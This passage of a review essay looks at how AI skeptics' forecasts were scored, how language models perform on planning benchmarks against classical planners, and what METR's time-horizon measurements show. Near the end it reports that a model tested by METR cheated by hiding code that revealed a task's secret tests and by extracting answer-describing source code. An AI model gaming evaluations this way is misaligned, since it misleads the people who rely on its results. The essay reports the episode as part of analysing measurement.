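Narrow ranges also tend to fail the test. The opposite of "seven to ten" is every other number, so a forecast that misses by one fails, while "at least seven" would have passed easily. Marcus objected that only about two such models existed when he made the prediction and that his number had surprised people. Someone else pointed out that people who followed chip production had expected dozens by mid-2023, so to them the forecast was timid.

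In January 2024, traders on a prediction market put the chance that GPT-5 would be released before 2025 at 76%. OpenAI didn't release it that year, so Marcus was right against the odds, and a score of zero gives him no credit for that. But his main claim was that there would be no massive advance, and he mentioned GPT-5 only in parentheses. One reply noted that the verdict could have flipped if OpenAI had simply named a reasoning model GPT-5. It would be fairer to score the two parts separately. Marcus was right about GPT-5 and, if reasoning models count as a massive advance, wrong about his main claim.

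Habryka allowed that someone could argue for four points or, at a stretch, five. Even so, two informed people scored the same seven predictions after the year had ended, and their scores were not within two points of each other.

### Predicting more of the same

Marcus also did his own scoring for 2025, counting 16 of his 17 predictions as correct. In nine of them, the main claim is that something will continue, such as copyright lawsuits, low profits or weak regulation. Four overlap so much that they are nearly one prediction: that generative AI would remain unreliable, that it would still make things up, that it would still reason badly, and that agents would be far from reliable. The first three of these are also among the nine. All four would have failed if models had suddenly become dependable, so Marcus earned four points for one sound judgment.

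Marcus took a bigger risk with a forecast tied to his bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. He predicted that no single system would solve more than four of a fixed list of difficult tasks by the end of 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, an outside assessment, agreed that he was right, finding that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task but not as many as four tasks.

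The count of 16 leaves out Marcus's medium-confidence predictions, including one that 2025 "could well be the year" when major AI companies' valuations started to fall. In the post that gave the count, he still thought valuations might rise before they fell. He also made new predictions for 2026, none of them about language-model agents. He expected these to be less accurate because the field had become more open to new ideas.

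On January 1, 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and longtime critic of AI hype, published three tables of dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He labeled each event "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050. Every January he marks the predictions as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Brooks is his own judge, but he fixed the list years in advance and keeps republishing it, so he can't quietly drop his misses. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) also has a section on what he failed to foresee.

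Brooks (2026) gave early verdicts on seven predictions with dates from 2026 to 2028 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Brooks graded all six "no earlier than" predictions as right and the only "by" prediction, that paying customers would be flying to the edge of space more than once a week by 2026, as wrong.

That split is expected given the wording. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the technology arrives early, so it stays correct even if the technology never arrives. Brooks predicted that a robot able to help elderly people wash and get out of bed would come no earlier than 2028. He now thinks it is much further away, but the prediction still counts as accurate. He is open about this, and expects to check off his dates for people on Mars as merely "not wrong".

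Predicting no change can still take knowledge when most people expect a lot of change. Brooks wrote in 2018 that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and he remembers that his pessimism offended people. The share in 2025 was below 8.5%. A scorer who compared him only with a forecaster who always predicts no change would miss that he did better than many of his contemporaries.

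Brooks also has a category he calls "hemming and hawing", for technology that seems to have arrived but falls short of what companies promised. He puts Waymo's driverless taxis there because people intervene remotely when the cars get stuck. But he agreed to count such cars for his prediction about taxi services in 50 cities, which made the prediction easier to refute. The category is reasonable for Waymo, but it could protect a skeptic about agents from almost any evidence. An agent that books a hundred appointments but asks its owner to approve each payment is not fully autonomous, so a critic who never specified how much human help to allow can always say it isn't what companies promised.

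### Scoring the reasons

In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer Dan Luu checked the reasons behind Zitron's predictions as well as their outcomes. Outcomes alone can't show whether a prediction was right through insight or luck. Zitron, a writer who also runs a public relations firm, has predicted that AI progress will end and AI companies will collapse. Most of the claims Luu discusses are about business, so his verdict is barely relevant to agents, but his method would work for predictions about them.

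In a November 2024 talk, for example, Zitron called Meta a dying company and said Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow and were forcing AI into their products out of desperation. Meta's revenue rose 22% in both 2024 and 2025, and the other two grew by 14% to 17% a year. Luu pointed out that Zitron had relied on an outside estimate of Facebook's traffic, though Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline. Zitron had also mocked as absurd Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot, which went on to reach 750 million. Luu noted that this contradicted Zitron's claim of desperation, because a company desperate enough to put AI everywhere could easily reach such a number.

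At least one claim does bear on agents. Zitron argued in 2024 that hallucinations had fallen as far as they would go, and that this capped what AI could do. Luu had pointed out the same year that a program can run a model in a loop until its code compiles and passes its tests. Such a loop catches many errors even when the model makes as many as before, so Zitron's conclusion did not follow even if he was right about hallucinations.

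Luu found Zitron wrong about nearly everything that could be checked. But he worked alone, on four hours' sleep, with open contempt for what he was reading, and he warned that his review almost certainly contained errors. A reader had already persuaded him that a prediction he had scored as being about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5. He doesn't grade everyone harshly, and has rated another programmer's predictions highly. Luu had also rescored the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions and found 7% accurate. Kurzweil's admirers often cite 86% for the same predictions, so the whole gap comes from the grading.

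In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander noted that newer models had quickly fixed most of the flaws Marcus had listed in earlier ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling* quotes Marcus's reply. He accepted that newer models were more likely to get any given example right, but saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone away. Both could be right. Marcus's lists described the models of the time correctly, and fixing the listed examples doesn't show that a model can handle new ones of the same kind. A fair test of the underlying problem would need fresh examples, like those Kambhampati's group made by renaming everything in Blocksworld.

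### Choosing which claims to score

Luu's review began with a Reddit post that mocked Zitron's record. Luu suspected that the poster had picked the worst failures, so he asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without steering it toward hits or misses, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He excluded claims that nothing could refute and claims that were bound to come true. One of the excluded predictions was that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, which is true of any company that spends more than it earns. Luu noted that enough predictions like that could give anyone an excellent Brier score.

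*Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) is the most systematic dataset of one skeptic's claims. Rather than pick claims himself, Dave Goldblatt had AI models extract 2,218 that he considered testable from 474 posts Marcus had published since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT then scored them against the evidence as of March 2, 2026. Marcus was more right than wrong, and did best on specific technical criticisms.

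Grading every claim prevents cherry-picking, but the total then depends on what counts as a claim, and this dataset counted even trivial statements. In a discussion among programmers reproduced on frontpage, one reader listed statements by Marcus that the dataset had marked "supported", including that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. Hundreds of easy points like that could hide a bad record on the claims people argue about.

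Another weakness, which Goldblatt conceded in the same discussion, is that no person had checked the verdicts. The main scoring by Claude also recorded no sources or reasoning for individual claims, so nobody can tell why it accepted one and rejected another. Goldblatt considered the dataset closer to a first draft than a final verdict, but thought the broad patterns were informative. For example, the models marked 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations as supported and 41% of 63 claims about an AI bubble as contradicted. These patterns are plausible, but the dataset counts a repeated complaint as many separate claims and gives a trivial remark the same weight as a forecast that an industry will crash. Another reader suggested linking claims into chains, so that a true detail would earn less credit if Marcus used it to support a false conclusion.

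Public ledgers of AI forecasts are more careful about sources. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links news stories to numbered predictions and keeps an archived copy of each story. Several of the predictions are optimists' claims, such as one that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The links don't judge whether a prediction was right, and some are weak. One connects a report that Sam Altman avoids using Codex himself to a forecast that AI would write 90% of code, but one executive's habits are almost no evidence about that forecast. AI Prophecy Index (2025) also leans toward people who take rapid progress seriously, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Any comparison between such a ledger and Goldblatt's dataset would reflect differences in their rules as much as differences between their forecasters.

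State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, grades its own forecasts and gives a written reason for each verdict, which makes generous grading easy to spot. For example, it gave a "Partial" to its prediction that President Trump would ban state AI laws by executive order and that the Supreme Court would find the order unconstitutional. Trump's order put pressure on the states through lawsuits and funding, and the court had made no such ruling by the time of publication.

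*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the future of AI and has a stricter rule for unclear wording. It uses the meaning a careful reader would have taken from the essay in 2024, even if another reading would be easier to defend now. Its author notes that the one verdict of "Wrong" depends on that choice, so readers who interpret the passage differently can change the grade.

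### Ten forecasts with odds

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published ten forecasts in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five tasks about an 80% chance and five harder ones about a 20% chance. She planned to rely on friends who know AI well to settle unclear cases, and to allow a model a budget of roughly what a person would charge for the same job.

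She scored the list on August 13, in Planned Obsolescence (2026), with a lot of help from two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol:

| Task | Chance given | Status in August |
|---|---|---|
| Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | 80% | Met |
| Match a top player at the game Slay the Spire 2 | 20% | Not met |
| Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | 80% | Unclear |
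| Organize a wedding for 100 guests | 20% | Clearly not met |
| Make a coherent four-minute video | 80% | Close |
| Make a short film of festival quality | 20% | Not met, but possible by December |
| Make a simple two-hour visual novel | 80% | Probably met |
| Make an excellent long text game or visual novel | 20% | Clearly not met |
| Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | 80% | Met |
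| Write a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue | 20% | Ambiguous |

The birthday party is the most relevant of these to everyday agents. The agent has to find a date, invite guests, track replies and order food within a budget. Cotra thought agents could do each part, but she hadn't seen one do the whole job. Fable guessed that one probably had without anyone documenting it, Sol thought none had, and Cotra leaned toward Sol's view. She also suspected that an agent could do it if someone spent more effort on the scaffold, and more money, than a child's party is worth. Nobody had run the test, so the verdict is based on guesses about why no example had turned up.

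A lack of examples is much stronger evidence about wedding planning. People would pay well for an agent that could handle the caterers, photographers and seating plan on its own, and Cotra was sure she would have heard about the first such wedding. She expected agents' weaknesses in reliability and judgment to matter a lot in a project of that size.

The wording of Cotra's mathematics forecast made it hard to grade. AI systems had proved or refuted more than a dozen open conjectures in the months before August, and she at first declared that AI had achieved the task. Several people then told her that agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. Her forecast had said "write", but she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, and she decided that AI had met it in spirit. That choice affects her score more than any other. If AI completes all five likelier tasks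 by the end of December and none of the harder ones, her average Brier score will be 0.04. Counting the mathematics paper as a success would worsen it to 0.10.

Even a forecaster as careful as Cotra can change the wording of a prediction. In January the Slay the Spire task was to match "a top player", but in August Cotra described it as matching a top player with 50 hours of practice. The change didn't affect the verdict, because agents with a scaffold built for the game had won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one.

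A score can also be wrong because the data behind it are wrong. Cotra predicted that AI companies' combined annualized revenue would reach about $17 billion in 2025, and the forecasting survey's organizers put the result at $30.5 billion. She had started from the organizers' 2024 figure of $4.5 billion, which one of her friends thought should have been about $6.4 billion. From that higher figure, the same growth rate would have given a prediction of about $24 billion, and she would have missed by about half as much.

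Cotra judged that AI was reaching her 2026 milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she thought also made them easier for AI. AI was furthest ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, where a program can often check the answer, and roughly on schedule for parties and weddings.

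## Whether models can now plan

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. Within a week Kambhampati's group had spent $1,897.55 running it and a smaller version, o1-mini, on PlanBench. The best earlier model in the group's tests had solved 62.6% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, and none had solved 5% of the disguised ones.

### What o1 could and could not do

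*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, where LRM stands for "large reasoning model", gave the first results. A month later Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, added other kinds of problem. The scores for o1-preview were:

| Problems | Correct |
|---|---|
| 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks | 97.8% |
| The same problems in the words of Mystery Blocksworld | 52.8% |
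| The same problems with random strings for names | 37.3% |
| 110 Blocksworld problems that need at least 20 steps | 23.6% |
| 200 Logistics problems | 94% |
| 200 Logistics problems with random strings for names | 52% |
| 55 Sokoban puzzles (pushing boxes around a grid) | 12.7% |

The Mystery Blocksworld prompts had been public for two years, so o1 could have been trained on them. The group made a new version disguised with random strings. o1-preview still solved more than a third of those problems, which memorizing the old prompts can't explain.

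o1-preview struggled more with longer problems than with strange names. Most of the long Blocksworld problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. The group suspected that OpenAI had limited how many reasoning tokens this early version could use, which may have lowered its scores.

The model was also bad at identifying problems that had no solution. The group gave it 100 Blocksworld problems with impossible goals, such as having C on D and D on C at once. It correctly labeled 27 as impossible and produced a full plan for 54. In one case, its answer counted a goal condition as met because the condition had been true briefly during the plan.

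After these results, the group narrowed its claim that "LLMs can't plan" to models without reasoning training. It had described language models as approximate retrievers, but now wrote that o1 seemed to be an approximate reasoner and "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier models. The group also wanted researchers to report cost and guarantees along with accuracy. A hundred problems cost $42.12 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved every PlanBench problem in a fraction of a second on a personal computer.

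Valmeekam and colleagues then put o1-preview in a loop with a program that checked its plans, as in LLM-Modulo. Within ten rounds, the model's score rose from 24% to 98% on the long Blocksworld problems and from 13% to 44% on Sokoban. A checker could also make up for a weaker model. On a calendar-scheduling test, GPT-4o-mini with a checker got 97% right for $2.48, compared with 94% for $2.70 when o1-mini worked alone.

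### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 six researchers at Apple argued that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle gets large enough. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could enlarge piece by piece:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
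- In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- Blocks World is a version of Blocksworld.

In tests where a simulator checked every move, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on was nearly perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. It began to fail at around eight disks, or 255 moves, and its accuracy fell to about zero on larger puzzles. The accuracy of the other reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, also fell to about zero, each past its own threshold. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, though they had plenty of tokens left.

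In the most damaging result, Shojaee and colleagues put the solution procedure for Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. They still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. The researchers suggested that current methods might be meeting "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning. But following a given procedure takes no search, so this failure is evidence about how well models carry out a plan and only weak evidence about how well they find one.

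Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by Claude Opus. One objection, that the Apple team had tested unsolvable river-crossing puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure, was plainly right. Under the puzzle's rules, a boat for three cannot get six or more pairs across.

Lawsen's other objection was that long solutions exceed the models' output limit. At roughly ten tokens a move, a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000 tokens, and the models could write only 64,000. The limit can't explain a collapse at eight disks, where the list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and argued that models choose to stop early. One model had written that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, nearly all the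 answers were right, though there were few trials. This is weak evidence of reasoning because the program is a standard textbook exercise.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each time from the current position. The model still failed at around eight disks. Two copies of it taking turns did worse and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) likewise found that no answer reached its token limit, so something else caused most of the failures.

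On River Crossing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which is easier than it sounds because one pair can ferry all the others over in turn. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings work.

Part of the Apple result held up. Reasoning models of early 2025 did fail at long, simple procedures, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed a solvable River Crossing puzzle that needs only 11 moves. The claim of "fundamental barriers" was a guess about future models based on evidence from one generation. According to The Decoder's *Researchers push back on Apple study*, researchers at the drug company Pfizer accepted the data but argued that only tests with tools show what models can do as agents. An agent asked to move 15 disks would be right to write a program to do it.

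### Against the best classical planners

The strongest evidence that models can now plan comes from Corrêa and two colleagues, all planning researchers. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the tasks. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some took more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and the validator VAL checked its plan. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task.

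In the version of their paper from May 2026, the totals out of 360 were:

| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
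| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Gemini's lead of 11 tasks is too small to show that it is the better planner, because a model's score varies from run to run. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved four more Blocksworld tasks with random strings than with ordinary names. But a model that was only retrieving partly memorized plans should not have scored close to these programs.

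The comparison looks different domain by domain. The last column says whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, in its written reasoning, identified the domain behind the random strings:

| Domain | Best classical planner | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile (robots painting tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
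| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 31 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 38 | 45 | 44 | No |

Classical planners still clearly outperform language models at Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved at least 253 tasks, more than Gemini did. The models did best where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions many times, as in Childsnack and Spanner.

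The last column matters because a model that recognizes a disguised domain, such as Sokoban, can use what it has read about it. If Gemini's success had depended on this, its score should have dropped much further in the four domains it never identified. It lost seven of 141 tasks there and seven of 104 in the domains it did identify. This check isn't conclusive, since a model might use a familiar structure without naming it, but it is strong evidence against simple recall.

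Gemini did draw on known methods. In Blocksworld it often put every block on the table and then built the goal, which wastes moves but always works. Applying a general method correctly to hundreds of new blocks can reasonably be called planning, and people do the same.

Language models still cost more to run than classical planners, a gap that Kambhampati's group pointed out in 2024. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and usually solved a task within seconds if they solved it at all. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used its entire allowance of 65,536 reasoning tokens on some of the disguised tasks. A planner is the better choice for anyone who already has a problem written in PDDL. Most people who want an errand done don't have one, and for them a model's ability to start from ordinary language may be worth the extra cost.

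### Results that point the other way

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2025) tested the separate skills that planning requires, using 1,040 open-ended questions from 13 domains. The paper, which appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, concludes that even the best models have "a very long way to go" before they can reliably plan. The best model overall, o1-preview, correctly predicted the effects of an action 89% of the time and chose a good next action 80% of the time. But it listed all the currently possible actions only 44% of the time, and it correctly named an action that would never become possible, or said that there was none, only 12% of the time.

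These results don't contradict those of Corrêa and colleagues, because the models are older. The 15 models included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT OSS, but not GPT-5 or any Gemini model. Kokel and colleagues also capped answers at 1,000 tokens, or 4,000 for GPT OSS, which probably hurt the reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model DeepSeek built it from, on six of the eight skills, which is hard to explain unless R1 was reaching the cap.

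The scoring was also strict, counting an answer as a complete failure if it left one action off a long list. Partial credit would have raised o1-preview's score from 44% to 57%. An agent needs only one good action at a time, unlike a planner that has to find every solution and so needs the whole list.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave the same questions to newer but small models (at most 27 billion weights) from the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8, Gemma 4 and Granite 3.3 families. They fitted the kind of statistical models exam boards use to separate a pupil's ability from a question's difficulty. Two abilities explained the answers better than one, and strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other. Judging what an action requires and changes improved with larger models and longer reasoning, but working out what can never happen,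 or what must happen on the way to a goal, hardly improved. A scaffold that had the models keep files of visited states and dead ends did not raise overall accuracy for seven of the eight models that could use it.

The same weakness may not persist in models as large as Gemini 3.1 Pro. But it matches o1-preview's trouble with impossible goals, and Corrêa and colleagues' test could not have revealed it because they scored only whether a model found a valid plan. The weakness would matter in practice for an agent. If no dentist in town takes the user's insurance, the agent should say so, but one that can't tell may keep searching or book a dentist who doesn't take the insurance.

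Language models can still fail at long plans, even in very simple settings. *SokoBench* (Monti et al., 2026) tested reasoning models on Sokoban puzzles simplified so that solution length was almost the only source of difficulty. The models got steadily worse once a puzzle needed more than 25 moves, and giving them planning tools helped only modestly. Monti et al. suspect that the cause is errors in counting and in keeping track of position. GPT-5, however, produced one valid Miconic plan of 1,729 steps, so no single length limit applies to every kind of problem.

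Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however long. They write that classical planners keep a decisive advantage when the task is to find the shortest plan. They leave open how well models handle plans that involve timing or quantities. Many everyday requests involve quantities, such as a budget.

On TravelPlanner, which includes budgets, o1-preview solved 10% of 180 requests in the easier, planning-only mode, up from GPT-4-Turbo's 4.4%. With a checker and up to ten rounds, o1-preview reached 65%. These results date from October 2024, and the models that later competed with classical planners are much stronger, so the results are weak evidence of how well models plan travel in 2026. But they show that skill at Blocksworld carries over poorly, since o1-preview had solved almost all of the small Blocksworld problems.

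### Scoring the claims

The claim that **models cannot find valid plans** did not hold up. Kambhampati's group had made it about autoregressive language models working by themselves, and Corrêa and colleagues gave their models no tools, no checker and no second try. The group could answer that reasoning models are a different kind of system, as it did with o1, whose workings were secret. That answer is much weaker for DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 of the new tasks. Its design is public, and it writes one token at a time like other language models but differs from them in its training.

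The claim was accurate about most models of its time, and it still fits models without reasoning training fairly well. GPT-4.1, one such model from 2025, solved 20 of the 360 tasks. The claim would have been right if it had made an exception for models trained in a new way.

The claim that **models cannot plan without familiar words** has also failed, and more decisively, since Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 tasks in which every name was a random string. Familiar words still help. Without them, GPT-5 solved a quarter fewer tasks and DeepSeek-R1 two-fifths fewer, so the group was right that models relied partly on the meanings of words.

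The skeptics' claim that models cannot guarantee a correct plan has held up. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on almost a third of the ordinary tasks, and nothing in its design prevents it from presenting an invalid plan as a valid one. In October 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that for safety-critical systems "high accuracies are not sufficient". No benchmark score can guarantee that a given plan is correct, so the group's advice to have a separate program check each plan still stands.

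These tests do not yet show whether models can plan ordinary errands when wishes are vague and information is incomplete. A fair trial would use new requests, current models and a fixed budget, and independent raters would judge whether each plan would have worked.

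## Whether agents can stay on course over long tasks

LeCun's formula, (1 − e)^n, predicts that an agent's chance of carrying out a plan falls exponentially with the number of steps. Testing this requires success rates for tasks of many different lengths. The best-known such data come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do by themselves.

### How METR measures a time horizon

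METR first measures how long its tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A program scores the results. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, an average that one very slow person can't raise by much.

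Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. For every agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. METR gives an equation for the curve that can be written as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when t equals h, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

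A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task repeated a thousand times, not as a long task. Debugging a complex system does count as a long task when each fix reveals a new problem.

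### From five minutes to a working week

In January 2026 METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on an enlarged set of 228 tasks. The table shows some of these, and adds Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the following month, with the interval that Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 min | 2 to 7 min |
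| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3 to 10 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h | 5 to 66 h |

By May 2026 METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably, and METR warned against trusting any figure above 16 hours. It published new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and models did worse on those that need judgment. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth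 of Human Work*, relays the main result that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown almost 500-fold since GPT-4o. That figure is rough because the tasks changed, but the growth would still be large after any plausible correction.

The doubling time is less certain. In March 2025 METR put it at seven months for the period since 2019. For models released since 2024, it was 109 days on the old set of tasks and 89 days on the enlarged set. With the enlarged set, estimates for older models fell and those for some newer ones rose, which METR attributes mainly to the different mix of tasks.

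### Why the newest figures are rough

Long tasks are expensive to make, and timing people on them is even more expensive. Of the 228 tasks, 31 took eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and it estimated the rest. When METR compared such estimates with later measurements, it concluded that 80% of them fell within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are this noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which makes the best models look better than they are.

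There are so few long tasks that a handful can move the measured horizon by hours. Without the publicly available tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about seven. Almost all the difference comes from a few machine-learning tasks on which it did far better than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and can double the 80% horizons.

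The time-horizon scale is uneven. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, while difficulty rose almost steadily outside that range. Progressing from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases. Their statistical model predicted held-out results better than METR's. They do not dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially.

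Cheating caused a different problem in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. In another task it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon depended on how METR counted these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
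| Leave those runs out | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count it as success | More than 270 h | Beyond the reliable range |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure is right for a customer, who wants the work done, but it makes the time horizon a poor measure of coherence, because a model that looks for the hidden tests may be staying focused on getting a high score.

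A broader criticism is that METR's tasks are too tidy. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. One extrapolation gave an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026. By Naam's ratios, the companies' data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from a different index of AI ability, not measured by METR, so the conversion may explain part of the gap. METR itself has long said that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. Its horizons are good evidence that agents can complete long, well-specified technical tasks, but they don't reliably show how long agents can do office work unsupervised.

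### Testing for a constant risk of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation of METR's first results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent runs the same small risk of fatal failure in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of success then halves with each further stretch of a fixed length, as a radioactive sample does:

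P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Setting the chance to 80% gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent. METR publishes both, which makes the prediction easy to check. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are those that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on from METR's older set of tasks, and Wikipedia's *METR* records the first pair for Claude Opus 4.6:

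| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, as first published | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | 12 h | A little over 1 h | About 0.1 |

METR corrected the curves in March 2026, when it found that its software had been making them all slightly too flat. Even so, all the ratios are well below 0.32. Success rates start to fall sooner than Ord's model predicts, but then fall more slowly.

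The mismatch is weaker evidence than it appears, because METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. METR describes it as something of an afterthought, read off a curve with only two adjustable parameters. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as having passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell to nine hours and its 80% horizon rose to more than two hours, making the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon at least 0.22. The apparent decline in this ratio from o3 to Claude Opus 4.6 may not be real, because curves that share one slope, and therefore one ratio, predicted held-out results better than curves with a separate slope for each model.

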